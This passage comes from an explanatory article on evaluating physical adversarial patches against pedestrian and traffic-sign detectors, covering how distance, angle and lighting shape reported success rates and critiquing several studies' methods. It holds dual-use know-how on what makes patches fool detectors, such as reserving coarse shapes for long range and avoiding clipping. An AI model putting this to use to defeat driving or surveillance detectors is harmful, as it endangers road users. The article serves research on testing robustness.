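Here *I* is a colour seen close up, *S* is the colour of the sky, *β* is the rate at which the air scatters light, and *I* with the subscript *d* is the colour seen from distance *d*. The sky term is the same for every part of the pattern, so subtracting one colour from another cancels it and leaves their original difference multiplied by *e* to the power −*βd*. Haze weakens the contrast of coarse and fine patterns by the same proportion, whereas blur mostly removes the fine ones.

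To check their simulation, the researchers photographed printed images at seven distances from 4 to 40 metres over five days. The average error of plain shrinking rose from about 0.11 to 0.16 as distance increased, while the error of a simulation with haze, blur and camera adjustments stayed near 0.11. This seemingly modest improvement had a large effect on the attack. Computing the pattern with the better simulation instead of plain shrinking raised the average success rate from 22% to 65% in physical tests at seven distances from 3.5 to 41 metres.

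Increasing the random variation instead did not help. When the researchers kept plain shrinking but made the random changes of colour and noise three times as large, the average fell to 10%. With changes ten times as large, it fell to 8%.

At short range, the detector receives both the coarse shapes and the fine texture of a pattern, but at long range it receives only the coarse shapes. If the coarse shapes that work at 40 metres differ from those that work at 4 metres, a single print can't contain both. In digital tests, two patterns computed in the same way from different random starting points each worked well either near or far, but not both, and they averaged only 56% and 43%. Two patterns are a small sample, but a method that reserved the coarse shapes for long range and the fine texture for short range averaged 73% in the same kind of test. It also raised the average in physical tests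 from 65% to 74%.

The researchers then tested that pattern at eight new distances. These are the shares of pedestrians that the detector missed:

| Distance | Adversarial sheet | Sheet of random colours | No sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 metres | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| 9 metres | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| 15 metres | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| 21 metres | 93% | 0% | 0% |
| 28 metres | 97% | 15% | 0% |
| 38 metres | 73% | 1% | 2% |
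| 45 metres | 65% | 20% | 29% |
| 50 metres | 100% | 100% | 98% |

Cheng and colleagues report an average success rate of 76% and conclude that the pattern is effective across the entire range. However, it hid only about 40% of pedestrians at 5 and 9 metres, compared with an average of 96% from 15 to 28 metres. The 100% success rate at 50 metres is not evidence that the pattern works, because the detector also missed 98% of pedestrians who held no sheet. At 45 metres, the detector missed 65% of pedestrians with the pattern, but it would probably have missed some of them anyway.

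The main test stopped at 41 metres because, beyond that distance, most of the three detectors checked found fewer than 60% of pedestrians even without an adversarial pattern. Their performance had begun to drop slightly at about 32 metres. These distances depend on the camera, software and target size, so other testers can't assume the same limits. The pattern itself transferred well between cameras, averaging 68% and 72% on two other phones.

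### Three kinds of angle

A tester who reports a 30-degree rotation needs to name the axis. Changing the horizontal viewing angle narrows the object's image and leaves its height nearly unchanged, so vertical stripes merge before horizontal ones. Changing the elevation angle shortens the image instead, so horizontal stripes merge first. In both cases, the side nearer the camera also looks larger.

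In-plane rotation means turning the object or the camera around the line of sight, as when someone tilts a phone. It preserves the object's size and proportions but changes the direction every shape points, and models may treat a tilted shape differently from an upright one. Some colours still blend because the rows of the pattern no longer line up with the rows of pixels, but this is a smaller change. This kind of rotation is rare for a sign on a post but happens to a patch when the person wearing it leans.

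A flat object's apparent width shrinks with the cosine of the angle it is turned, so small turns have little effect. Turning it by 15 degrees reduces the width by 3.4%, 30 degrees by 13%, 45 degrees by 29%, 60 degrees by 50% and 75 degrees by 74%. Bagley and colleagues' elevation sweep shortened the patch by at most 6%, so it was a much milder test than their horizontal sweep, which narrowed it by up to 29%.

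For a camera on a wall or pole, the elevation angle changes with distance. *AdvSerial* (2026), a study of attacks on pedestrian detectors, placed cameras 3 metres up indoors and 5 metres up outdoors. From a height of 5 metres, a camera looks down at about 36 degrees towards a patch 1.3 metres above the ground and 5 metres away, but at only about 10 degrees if the patch is 20 metres away. As the person walks away, the patch appears smaller but less foreshortened. *AdvSerial* reports no significant difference in success between the indoor and outdoor tests and averages them. Because camera height and surroundings both differed between the tests, the comparison can't isolate the effect of elevation angle.

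The formula also assumes a flat object, but clothing wraps around the body. A sheet held in front of the chest has almost no width from the side, while a pattern that covers a whole outfit always has some part facing the camera. Cheng and colleagues' patterned clothing averaged a 76% success rate from the front and back and 61% from the side, over the same distances as the sheet. Ordinary clothing scored close to zero from the front and back, and zero from the side.

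### A test in which distance mattered more

In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied patches that follow the edge of a traffic sign and leave its symbol clear. They printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone in daylight at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres and at −15, 0 and 15 degrees. They cropped the photographs before classification. All four classifiers in the study classified the clean prints correctly in every condition.

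Counting any wrong answer as a success, the patches succeeded 78.3% of the time across the nine conditions against the classifier they were computed for, and between 43.3% and 51.7% of the time against the other three. Against the first classifier, success fell as distance grew but was similar at all three angles.

The test changed distance much more than angle, so it doesn't show that such patches are sensitive to distance and robust to angle. Going from 0.5 to 1.5 metres reduces the width of the sign's image by two-thirds, while turning the sign by 15 degrees reduces it by only 3.4%. A similar result at 60 degrees would have been much better evidence that angle matters little.

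The optimisation also prepared the patterns better for changes in angle than for changes in distance. Ji and colleagues simulated rotations of up to 15 degrees either way but varied the size of the sign by only 10%. If those rotations were in-plane, as is usual for image rotation, the simulation also left out the slanted views used in the physical test, but a 15-degree slant is a small change compared with a threefold change in size.

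Ji and colleagues suggest that distance worsened the results partly because the prints were much smaller than real signs, which reduced image quality. By the width formula, a 21-centimetre-wide print at these three distances is as many pixels wide as a 0.76-metre sign at about 1.8, 3.6 and 5.4 metres. The furthest condition is therefore equivalent to viewing a real sign from less than 18 feet away.

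A shortage of pixels may not be the whole explanation. The photographs were 3,072 pixels wide, so a print that filled only a tenth of that width at 1.5 metres would still span about 307 pixels, more than twice the width of the 128 by 128 images the classifiers took. Focus, the camera's processing or a slightly looser crop could also have contributed, especially since the edge pattern was only about 5 pixels wide at the classifiers' resolution.

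### Sweeping the angle at a fixed distance

*AngleRoCL* covers a much wider range of angles. Its patches are pictures made by an image generator, and an attack succeeds when a detector mistakes one for a stop sign. The study adds a learned code word to the written prompts of two existing generation methods, NDDA and MAGIC, to make the patches work from more angles.

For the main physical test, the researchers printed 25 patches from each method and photographed them beside a road at one distance, from 15 horizontal angles between −70 and 70 degrees in steps of 10. They then ran five detectors on the photographs. The code word raised the average success rate from 28.37% to 51.75% for NDDA and from 22.72% to 65.86% for MAGIC. Even the best method's success rate varied between detectors, from 27.73% on YOLOv3 to 89.60% on RT-DETR.

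An older kind of patch scored 0% on all five detectors, even when viewed head-on, so its scores can't show how angle affects it. *AngleRoCL* nevertheless presents the result as a sign of how sensitive traditional patches are to their environment.

The success rates are averages over the tested angles, which the study defines as

$$\text{angle-aware attack success rate} = \int_{\Omega} w(\theta)\,\text{ASR}(\theta)\,d\theta$$

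where *Ω* is the range of angles, *ASR*(*θ*) is the ordinary attack success rate at angle *θ*, and the weights *w*(*θ*) add up to 1. With equal weights, a patch that works half the time at every angle scores 50%. So does one that always works within 45 degrees of head-on and never works beyond that, if the range is −90 to 90 degrees. These patches have very different operational envelopes, and only the separate rates for each angle can distinguish them.

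The average also depends on the range of angles tested. In a digital sweep, the researchers placed 100 patches from each generator in six street scenes and simulated views from −90 to 90 degrees in 1-degree steps. A third of that range lies beyond ±60 degrees, where the patch appears less than half its full width. With the code word, NDDA averaged 36.02% and MAGIC 32.51%, both lower than in the physical test. The physical sweep left out the steepest angles and used a different scene and a smaller selection of patches, so its higher averages don't show that printing improved the patches. The scene alone made a large difference, with NDDA's code-word results ranging from 24.24% to 47.61% across the six digital scenes at the same angles.

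Even an ordinary stop sign is hard to recognise from the side. *AngleRoCL* also tested pictures generated from the plain prompt "a photo of a stop sign", without the changes meant to make the others adversarial. In simulated views over the same range, the detectors reported a stop sign in 60.35% of cases on average. This average is a more useful benchmark for the other rates than 100%.

The researchers optimised the code word at only nine angles: 0 degrees, and 15, 30, 60 and 75 degrees to either side. The physical test used 15 angles, ten of which were not among these nine. For comparison, they also optimised the pixels of some patches directly. Those patches did well at the training angles but poorly at others, much like the cat picture computed for five magnifications.

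## How does lighting change the result, and how is it measured?

Moving the camera changes how many pixels a pattern covers, while changing the light alters the colours and contrasts within those pixels. For others to repeat a lighting condition, the tester has to measure the light on the object and record the camera's settings.

### Lux and nits

Illuminance is the light falling on a surface, measured in lux. A tester can measure it by holding a light meter against the object, facing the same way as the surface. Luminance is the light leaving the surface towards the viewer, measured in candelas per square metre, or nits. A camera responds to luminance, which is why white paper and black ink produce different pixel values under the same illuminance.

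A matt surface scatters light so that it looks equally bright from every direction. For such a surface,

$$L = \frac{\rho E}{\pi}$$

where *L* is the luminance in nits, *E* the illuminance in lux and *ρ* the reflectance, the share of the incoming light that the surface reflects. The *π* comes from adding up the light that leaves in all directions. At an angle *θ* from the perpendicular, the surface presents less area, in proportion to cos *θ*, so the total is

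$$\int_0^{2\pi}\!\!\int_0^{\pi/2} L\cos\theta\,\sin\theta\;d\theta\,d\varphi = \pi L$$

where *φ* is the direction around the perpendicular. This total must equal the reflected light, *ρE*, and dividing by *π* gives the formula.

Suppose a poster's white paper reflects 80% of the light and its black ink reflects 5%. In an office at 500 lux, the paper has a luminance of about 127 nits and the ink about 8 nits. In sunshine at 50,000 lux, the paper has about 12,700 nits and the ink about 800. The paper is 16 times as bright as the ink in both places, so stronger light alone doesn't reduce the contrast of a matt print. The pattern can still lose contrast in the camera, or when a reflection or shadow falls across it.

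The lumens on a light bulb's label measure the total light it emits, not how much reaches the object. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero used a halogen bulb rated at 390 lumens and an LED rated at 450. If the halogen bulb shone evenly in all directions, the light reaching an object would be about 31 lux at 1 metre and 8 lux at 2 metres. The bulbs differed in output and probably in colour, so switching between them could not isolate the effect of either.

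### Brightness and exposure

Each pixel on a camera's sensor collects light while the shutter is open. Its reading rises in proportion to the luminance and the exposure time until it reaches a maximum. Anything brighter is recorded at that maximum too, which photographers call clipping. Suppose a camera with a fixed exposure records the poster's white paper at 80% of the maximum when the illuminance is 100 lux. These would be its readings in other light:

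| Illuminance | White paper (reflects 80%) | Grey ink (reflects 40%) | Black ink (reflects 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 lux | 20% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 lux | 80% | 40% | 5% |
| 200 lux | 100% (clipped) | 80% | 10% |
| 300 lux | 100% (clipped) | 100% (clipped) | 15% |

At 300 lux, the white and grey areas look identical in the photograph, so any shapes they formed disappear. At 25 lux, the shapes remain, but the sensor's random noise is larger relative to the readings and can hide faint differences.

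Automatic exposure prevents much of this clipping by shortening the exposure as the light gets stronger. But cameras often choose the exposure from the whole scene, so under the same illuminance a patch may clip in front of a dark wall but not in front of a white one. If the background changes as the camera moves around the object, the exposure may change too, and the tester could mistake its effect for an effect of viewing angle.

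Testers need to record the shutter time, aperture, sensitivity and white balance, and whether they fixed these settings or left them on automatic. *Invisible Perturbations* (2020) tests an attack that shines a rapidly changing light on an object to exploit the way many cameras read their sensors row by row. The targeted success rate was 84% with an exposure of 1/2000 of a second and 72% with 1/750. A printed pattern doesn't flicker, so we can learn little about posters from the size of this difference, but the researchers were right to hold the exposure constant across the photographs they compared.

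The camera's image processing also affects the result. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) fed the same altered sensor data through several image processors, which convert raw readings into a finished picture. Some alterations fooled a classifier through one processor but succeeded less than 8% of the time through the others. These alterations were designed to work through only one processor and were added directly to the data, so an ordinary patch would probably be less sensitive to a change of camera. Even so, reporting only the exposure leaves out part of the test condition.

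### Colour, shadow and glare

How much light a surface reflects depends on the light's colour. Red ink reflects mostly red light, so it looks nearly black under a blue lamp. White light also varies in colour. The tests in *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (2023) used warm indoor light with a colour temperature of about 3,000 kelvin and daylight of about 6,500 kelvin, which is much bluer. A camera's white balance compensates for some of this variation by rescaling red, green and blue, but it can't recover colours that the lamp hardly illuminated.

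Colour errors can decide whether an attack works. In *GRAPHITE* (2020), the blues of a stop sign designed to be classified as "Turn Left Ahead" looked very different in photographs from those in the digital design. Darkening the colours digitally raised the success rate from 0% to 52.9%, with the sign's position and shape unchanged. The sign also worked better indoors than outdoors, which the researchers linked to their inaccurate model of sun glare.

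Illuminance from a distant lamp is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the light and the perpendicular to the surface, so turning a poster from facing the lamp to 60 degrees away halves the illuminance. This darkens the whole poster evenly, but a shadow can darken just part of it. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), a study of printed patches on roads, lists 111,000 lux for bright sunlight and 20,000 lux for light from a clear midday sky. If a branch shades part of a poster from the sun but not from the sky, the white paper in its shadow has about the same luminance as a sunlit grey that reflects 14% of the light. The shadow's edge could stand out more than many edges in the adversarial pattern.

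Glare is light that a glossy surface reflects like a mirror, without being coloured by the print. It adds about the same luminance to white paper and black ink. If the office poster had a glossy coating that reflected 4% of the light from a window of 3,000 nits, the reflection would add 120 nits to both. The paper would then have 247 nits and the ink 128, so the ratio between them would fall from 16 to about 2.

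A mirror-like reflection reaches the camera only from certain positions. If a patch works at 15 and 45 degrees but fails at 30, glare may be the cause, and the tester can check by moving the lamp and retaking the photographs. *Powerful Physical Adversarial Examples Against Practical Face Recognition Systems* (2022) describes moving the camera through an arc of about 45 degrees, roughly 15 centimetres from the print, to capture this effect. It also specifies two brightness levels, 800 and 1,200 lux, which another laboratory could reproduce.

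### "Indoor" and "outdoor" are not repeatable conditions

Direct sunlight can exceed 100,000 lux, while a road under street lamps may receive less than 100. The word "outdoor" covers both and doesn't specify the light's colour or direction. "Indoor" is also too vague, because a desk beside a window can receive far more light than one at the back of the same room. Eykholt and colleagues' original protocol did not control the light, so two photographs with the same label could have had very different lighting.

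More detailed names for lighting conditions help only a little. Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, photographed a printed rim around a number plate from 5 to 50 feet away and up to 20 feet to either side. They did this in full sunlight, at dusk, at night under dim street lighting, and at night with a camera flash. Another team could use the same positions, but "dusk" does not specify a light level, and the light at dusk changes within minutes.

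Kalidasu and Ganapathy's flash condition is also an exception to the formula for matt surfaces. A number plate is retroreflective, meaning it sends much of the light back towards its source, and the flash sits next to the lens. The rim was on matt paper, which scatters the flash in all directions. An exposure short enough to keep the plate readable could therefore leave the rim very dark. They expected the attack to fail in this condition, and a lux reading alone would not explain why.

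A more useful record includes the illuminance on the object, the type and position of the light source, and the camera settings. Outdoors, the tester should measure illuminance with every photograph, because a passing cloud can change the light between the clean control and the adversarial photograph.

### The same scene under changing light

Schack and colleagues kept the scene fixed and changed the light. They arranged a bottle, a cup, a potted plant in a vase, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person indoors, and filmed them with a webcam. One printed patch, called "global", was meant to suppress all of YOLOv3's detections from anywhere in the frame. Another, called "local", had to overlap an object to hide it from YOLOv5. They repeated the brightness and colour tests with another camera.

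They varied the illuminance from 4 to 61 lux with a fixed exposure time, chosen so that the scene looked natural at a reported 15 nits. They may have meant 15 lux. By the formula, white paper that reflects 80% of the light would reach 15 nits only at about 59 lux. That is near the top of the range and would leave little room for the overexposure they went on to study.

In dimmer light, the global patch worked about as well as before. As the light grew stronger and the image began to clip, the patch lost its effect, until YOLOv3 performed as well as it did without the patch. When the researchers added the patch digitally and changed the brightness in software, it worked consistently over the whole range, so a digital test alone would have missed this failure.

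Even matching the room's illuminance to brightness in the images was difficult. The illuminance changed about fifteenfold, but the brightness values the researchers calculated from the images rose less than fourfold, from 68 to 243. Image files normally store brightness on a compressed scale, so scaling pixel values in proportion to lux does not reproduce a change in the room's light.

The local patch behaved differently. These are YOLOv5's average confidence scores for four of the objects, with lower scores meaning a stronger attack:

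| Light and patch | Person | Bottle | Plant | Tennis racket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal light, no patch | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 6 lux, patch | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 15 lux, patch | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| 35 lux, patch | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| 61 lux, patch | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.71 |

Brighter light helped the patch hide the person and the bottle, but it made the tennis racket easier to detect. Schack and colleagues suggest that the local patch had fewer bright spots and so clipped less, though they say the differences need further testing. The table gives scores without a patch only in normal light, so some of the low scores in bright light could come from overexposure of the objects themselves.

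The image clipped at 61 lux because the exposure suited a darker scene. With a shorter exposure, the global patch might have worked at 61 lux and in much brighter light. These results don't show that patches fail in strong light, because 61 lux is dim even for a room.

For the colour sweep, the researchers changed the hue of an RGB bulb, measured in degrees around a colour wheel where red is 0, green is 120 and blue is 240. Without a patch, YOLOv3 performed consistently under every hue. The global patch failed between about 200 and 300 degrees, from blue to magenta. When the researchers changed the image's hue digitally instead, they saw only slight disturbances, between 150 and 200 degrees.

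A coloured lamp affects a pattern differently from a digital hue change. The digital change turns red and yellow into two other colours, so the areas remain distinct. Blue light darkens both red and yellow inks, which can merge areas that must stay distinct for the pattern to work. Schack and colleagues also point to the scarcity of red and violet images in the training data. That explanation fits the patch better than the detector, because the detector worked with those colours when there was no patch.

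They then trained a small neural network to find the digital changes in brightness, contrast, hue and saturation that best reproduced the coloured light. In one example, YOLOv3's mean average precision with the patch was 0.40 in the real scene and 0.14 in the best digital match, so the digital version made the attack look much stronger than it was. But they trained the network on only 23 images and tested it on one. A better network might have narrowed the gap.

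The hue sweep did not isolate hue either. Between hue settings of 42 and 43 degrees, YOLOv5's confidence in the bottle with the local patch fell from 0.35 to 0, and its confidence in the person fell from 0.60 to 0.31. A one-degree change in hue is unlikely to explain drops this large. Schack and colleagues acknowledge that the bulb also affected brightness and other colour properties.

The rotation results given earlier were for the global patch. The researchers describe the local patch as working fairly well up to 30 degrees around every axis, but the results varied widely between objects. Around one axis, a 30-degree tilt in one direction left the cup undetected, while the same tilt in the other direction raised the detector's confidence to 0.43. The tennis racket scored 0.13 with the patch facing the camera, and 0.60 and 0.77 at the two 30-degree tilts. Uneven light could contribute, because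 tilting the paper towards a lamp makes it brighter. The tilted patch may also have covered less of the object. Testing a plain patch at the same tilts would help to separate these explanations.

### Printed objects by day and night

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a printed test over a much wider range of measured light. The researchers used an image generator to make pictures that a detector would mistake for traffic signs, and printed them as posters 60 centimetres square. They filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away, at several angles, and counted the share of frames in which the detector reported the intended sign:

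| Intended sign | Sunny, about 18,000 lux | Cloudy, about 7,000 lux | Night, about 80 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 85.4% | 74.7% | 47.8% |
| Speed limit of 5 km/h | 97.7% | 98.8% | 96.6% |

At night, the false stop sign lost much of its effect, especially at longer distances, but the false speed-limit sign was almost unaffected. The patterns may not be the only reason for this difference, because the researchers tested the two signs on detectors trained on different pictures. The rates also count every frame, whether or not the detector would have recognised a real sign in the same place. If the detector also misses many real stop signs at 80 lux, 47.8% could be close to the highest rate a false one can achieve.

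*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* found the opposite effect. It tested photographs of 30 printed patches at five light levels, and the attacks weakened as the light grew stronger. The levels are numbered from 1 to 5, so they are hard to compare with 80 or 18,000 lux. Both results can be right because the attacks have different aims. Dim light can make a detector less confident about everything in view, which helps a patch that hides a person but hurts a poster that has to be detected as a stop sign.

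*TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) tested printed patches that work only when sound waves disturb the camera's image stabilisation and blur the picture. Some patches hid a real stop sign and others created a false one. The researchers drove towards the patches in daylight (2,000 lux), at dusk (400 lux) and against the light (100 lux). They report success rates of nearly 100% in all three conditions, and attribute this to simulating random changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue while computing the patches.

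Those rates are easier to reach than they sound. Zhu and colleagues scored each video by its best run of 50, 100 or 150 consecutive frames, and a typical video had about 300. A patch that worked for five seconds in a row and failed for the other five could therefore score 100%. The brightest condition was also only about a ninth as bright as the sunny traffic-sign test. The results suggest that the patches can work for several seconds at each light level, but don't show what share of camera positions they work from.

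*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes patches on coated paper, filmed from the air on grey, white and blue cars. The researchers scored them by a measure of the detector's confidence, on which lower values mean a stronger attack. In a car park, one type of patch scored 0.208, 0.509 and 0.746. Each score came from a different combination of car and lighting, so we can't tell from them how much of the variation was due to the light.

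### Sunlight on a screen and light from a projector

Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, attached flat screens to a parked car and switched the displayed patterns as the camera moved. They filmed from 4 metres away over a quarter-circle and counted the frames in which YOLOv2 failed to report a car. They computed three sets of patterns, each with a different objective:

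| Quantity the pattern was computed to lower | Underground car park | Outdoors, sunny noon |
|---|---|---|
| Score for any object being present | 40% | 15% |
| Score for "car" | 41.3% | 21.6% |
| Product of the two scores | 80% | 23.2% |

Hoory and colleagues conclude that the attack is ineffective in sunny conditions. They explain that sunlight raised the overall brightness and reflected off the screens, so the camera could not capture the patterns properly.

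The same sunlight would have affected a paper patch differently. Suppose a screen's white areas emit 300 nits and its black areas 1 nit, and its surface scatters 2% of incoming light. At 100 lux, white is nearly 200 times as bright as black. At 50,000 lux, the scattered sunlight adds about 318 nits to both, and white is only about twice as bright as black. On the matt poster, white paper would still be 16 times as bright as black ink. At an exposure suited to that poster, the whole screen would look dark, because even its white areas would be dimmer than the poster's black ink.

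Some patches trained in indoor light still work outside. *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) reports that changing patches carried by another car remained effective at various times of day, but could be improved for very harsh light. It is hard to say why the two experiments differ without illuminance readings and screen brightness for both.

A projector has a similar weakness in sunlight because its light competes with the light already on the object. If *E* with the subscript *a* is the ambient illuminance and *E* with the subscript *p* is the illuminance that the projector adds, the luminance of a matt surface is

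$$L = \frac{\rho\,(E_a + E_p)}{\pi}$$

If a projector adds 1,000 lux to the bright parts of a pattern and nothing to the dark parts, the bright parts are 11 times as bright as the dark ones at 100 lux of ambient light, 3.5 times as bright at 400 lux, and only 1.06 times as bright at 18,000 lux. This drop in contrast fits the results of *SwitchPatch* (2025), which studied patches that become adversarial when an attacker shines coloured light on them. The patches worked better at night than by day, and their success rate was close to zero in strong daylight.

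*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* tested a projected patch under ambient light of 100, 200 and 400 lux, measured with a light meter. The researchers projected the patch, 4.5 centimetres square, onto a toy-sized car and measured how much it reduced YOLOv3's confidence. They combined the three light levels with three projectors, three distances and three angles in 81 runs. The median reduction was 12.67% at 100 lux, 10.56% at 200 and 8.86% at 400. An analysis of variance gave a *p*-value of 0.332, meaning that differences at least this large would be fairly common if ambient light had no effect.

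The researchers conclude that the attack is robust to different lighting conditions, but the evidence for this is weak. The median reduction falls steadily as the light increases, as the formula predicts, and variation from other factors could have hidden a real effect. For example, the median reduction ranged from 0.65% at half a metre to 76.53% at 1.5 metres. It was also much higher with the strongest projector (29.60%) than with the other two (9.18% and 6.74%), though this difference was not statistically significant either.

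The colour of the surface also mattered. In another test, at 100 lux, projected patches removed all of a detector's confidence in white, light grey and yellow cups, but only 44.76% of its confidence in a blue one. A blue surface reflects little red or yellow light, so those parts of a projected pattern show up poorly on it.

The computer improved each patch while the projector displayed it, so the pattern could adapt to the room's light during the run. The 81 runs therefore show how well an attacker could produce a patch at each light level. To find out whether a finished patch still works when the light changes, the tester would have to stop the optimisation at 100 lux and show the same pattern at 400 lux.

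## How are the ranges chosen?

A tester has to choose the range before taking any photographs. The same altered stop sign might score very differently from 5 to 40 feet than from 40 to 200 feet, and a paper could present either result as evidence of a robust attack.

A tester may choose the distances and angles at which a real camera would see the object, or scale the distances to the object's size. The range may match the simulated views used to compute the pattern, or the positions in an earlier study. It may end where the model stops recognising the clean object, or be limited by the size of the laboratory.

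### Stated and unstated reasons

Eykholt and colleagues say that the view of a road sign changes rapidly as a car approaches, and that the angle also changes when the car turns, changes lanes or follows a curve. This explains why they varied distance and angle, but not why they stopped at 40 feet and 60 degrees. They also tested stickers on a microwave and a coffee mug, using shorter ranges because, they say, these objects are smaller than a road sign.

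Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, filmed full-size printed stop signs from 45 metres down to 4 metres. They chose 45 metres because it exceeded the distances in earlier studies and is roughly the shortest braking distance at 50 mph, which is faster than cars usually go on roads with stop signs. They chose 4 metres because the stop line disappears from the camera's view at that distance. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* instead started each run beyond the distance at which the car being tested detected an unaltered sign, about 50 metres, and placed the signs as US traffic law requires.

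Other reasons have to be inferred. Ji and colleagues probably matched their largest viewing angle, 15 degrees, to the largest rotation in their simulation, but they don't say so. Chen and colleagues reused Eykholt and colleagues' 15 positions. This made the results easier to compare, but it also carried over any weakness in the choice of positions. Bagley and colleagues might have stopped at 9 metres because of the size of their laboratory, but that is a guess.

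Two recent studies give no reason for the distances they used. In *Breaking Barriers in Physical-World Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Chou and colleagues (2024) photographed small prints from 10 to 20 centimetres away. In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) put patches on a stop sign 0.30 to 0.90 metres in front of a scale-model car.

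These distances are hard to compare because the objects differ so much in size. The fourth column of this table therefore gives the distances at which a stop sign 76 centimetres across would look equally large:

| Study and object | Distances | Horizontal angles | Equivalent distances for a stop sign | Authors' reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues: stop sign, 76 cm | 5–40 feet | 0 to 60 degrees | 5–40 feet | Distance and angle change fastest on the road |
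| The same: microwave, 24 cm high | 2–20 feet | 0 to 15 degrees | 6–63 feet | Smaller object |
| The same: mug, 11.2 cm high | 8–32 inches | 0 to 15 degrees | 5–18 feet | Smaller object |
| Yan and colleagues: worn patch, 24 cm | 0.5–1.5 metres | −30 to 30 degrees | 5–16 feet | Near, medium and far range in surveillance |
| Wang, Chou and colleagues: prints, 10 cm | 10–20 cm | 15 to 45 degrees | 2.5–5 feet | None given |
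| D'Urso and colleagues: stop sign, size not given | 0.30–0.90 metres | Not varied | Unknown | None given |
| Wang, Luo and colleagues: full-size stop sign | 4–45 metres | Changed during the approach | 13–148 feet | Braking distance and view of the stop line |

Eykholt and colleagues shortened the ranges for the smaller objects, but not in proportion to size. The road-sign range scaled down to the mug's height would be about 9 to 71 inches, but they stopped at 32 inches. For the microwave, the scaled range would be about 1.6 to 12.6 feet, but they tested up to 20 feet.

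The end point of a range can greatly affect the success rate, as the mug test shows. The classifier gave the target answer, "cash machine", in 9 of the 10 photographs taken from up to 24 inches, but in only 1 of the 4 taken from 28 and 32 inches. The overall success rate was 71.4%, but it would have been 100% if the sweep had ended at 20 inches, and probably much lower if it had continued to 71 inches. The microwave sticker produced its target answer, "phone", in 9 of 10 photographs, including the one from 20 feet. That range is much more demanding for its size than the mug's, although the classifier's confidence at 20 feet was only 0.31.

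### How far away does a car need to see a sign?

At 30 mph a car travels 44 feet per second, so it covers the whole 40-foot range in about 0.9 seconds. Road engineers work with much longer distances. The stopping sight distance is the length of road a driver needs to see ahead in order to notice a hazard and stop before reaching it. TxDOT's *Sight Distance*, from the Texas Department of Transportation, calculates it as

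$$D = 1.47\,V\,t + \frac{1.075\,V^2}{a}$$

where *D* is the distance in feet, *V* the speed in miles per hour, *t* the reaction time in seconds and *a* the deceleration in feet per second squared. The first term is the distance the car covers before the driver brakes, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. The constants convert the units. With a reaction time of 2.5 seconds and a deceleration of 11.2, a car at 30 mph needs 110 feet to react and 86 feet to brake. The total is 197 feet, which engineers round up to 200.

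These assumptions are deliberately cautious. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Engineering and Technical Concepts* also describes an average driver, who reacts in 1.1 seconds and brakes harder. This driver needs 105 feet to stop at 30 mph and 40 feet at 15 mph, so the stationary sweep matches an average driver's stopping distance in a very slow car.

A computer may react faster than a person, but the car still needs distance to brake. To stop from 30 mph within 40 feet, even with no delay, it would have to brake at about 0.75 g. FHWA puts emergency braking at 0.7 g or better for most vehicles and at 0.85 g or more for some with good tyres on good pavement. Stopping sight distance assumes a hazard 2 feet high, such as another car's tail lights, and was not devised for reading signs, but it is still a useful guide. It suggests that a test of an attack on a car at 30 mph should begin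 well beyond 40 feet.

Eykholt and colleagues' moving-car test began much further away than their stationary test, at about 250 feet, with speeds of up to 20 mph. It therefore covered the longer distances that the stationary test left out, but without a separate success rate for each distance.

The far end of the range matters because a car reaches it first. If a pattern hides a stop sign only within 40 feet, the car may already have recognised the sign and begun to brake before then. Lu and colleagues made a similar argument in 2017. They proposed a running majority vote over video frames, which would begin with many correct detections because the attacks they tested were weaker at a distance. A false sign also has to work from far away for the car to stop for it. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* measured how often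 a vehicle stopped for a false stop sign, and attributed its posters' advantage over an older attack mainly to the detector recognising them from farther away.

Wang, Luo and colleagues measured how often four detectors found clean and altered signs in each part of the 4-to-45-metre range, then fed those rates into a driving simulator. They ran five combinations of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed, and the simulated car never crossed the stop line.

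Under one attack, for example, the detector YOLOv3 still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. The researchers put the car's braking distance at 30 mph at about 15 metres, so the car was already tracking the sign before it had to brake. The simulator dropped detections at random, whereas real misses may come in long runs, so it could understate the effect of some attacks. Even so, an attack that hides the sign in fewer than 10% of frames at the critical distance is unlikely to succeed.

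### When the range extends too far

A longer range is not automatically a better test. Wang, Luo and colleagues reproduced Eykholt and colleagues' method in a version aimed at the detector YOLOv2. These are the shares of frames in which YOLOv2 found the sign:

| Distance | Clean sign | Altered sign |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 metres | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 metres | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 metres | 71.3% | 76.2% |
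| 15–20 metres | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 metres | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 metres (four bands) | 0% | 0% |

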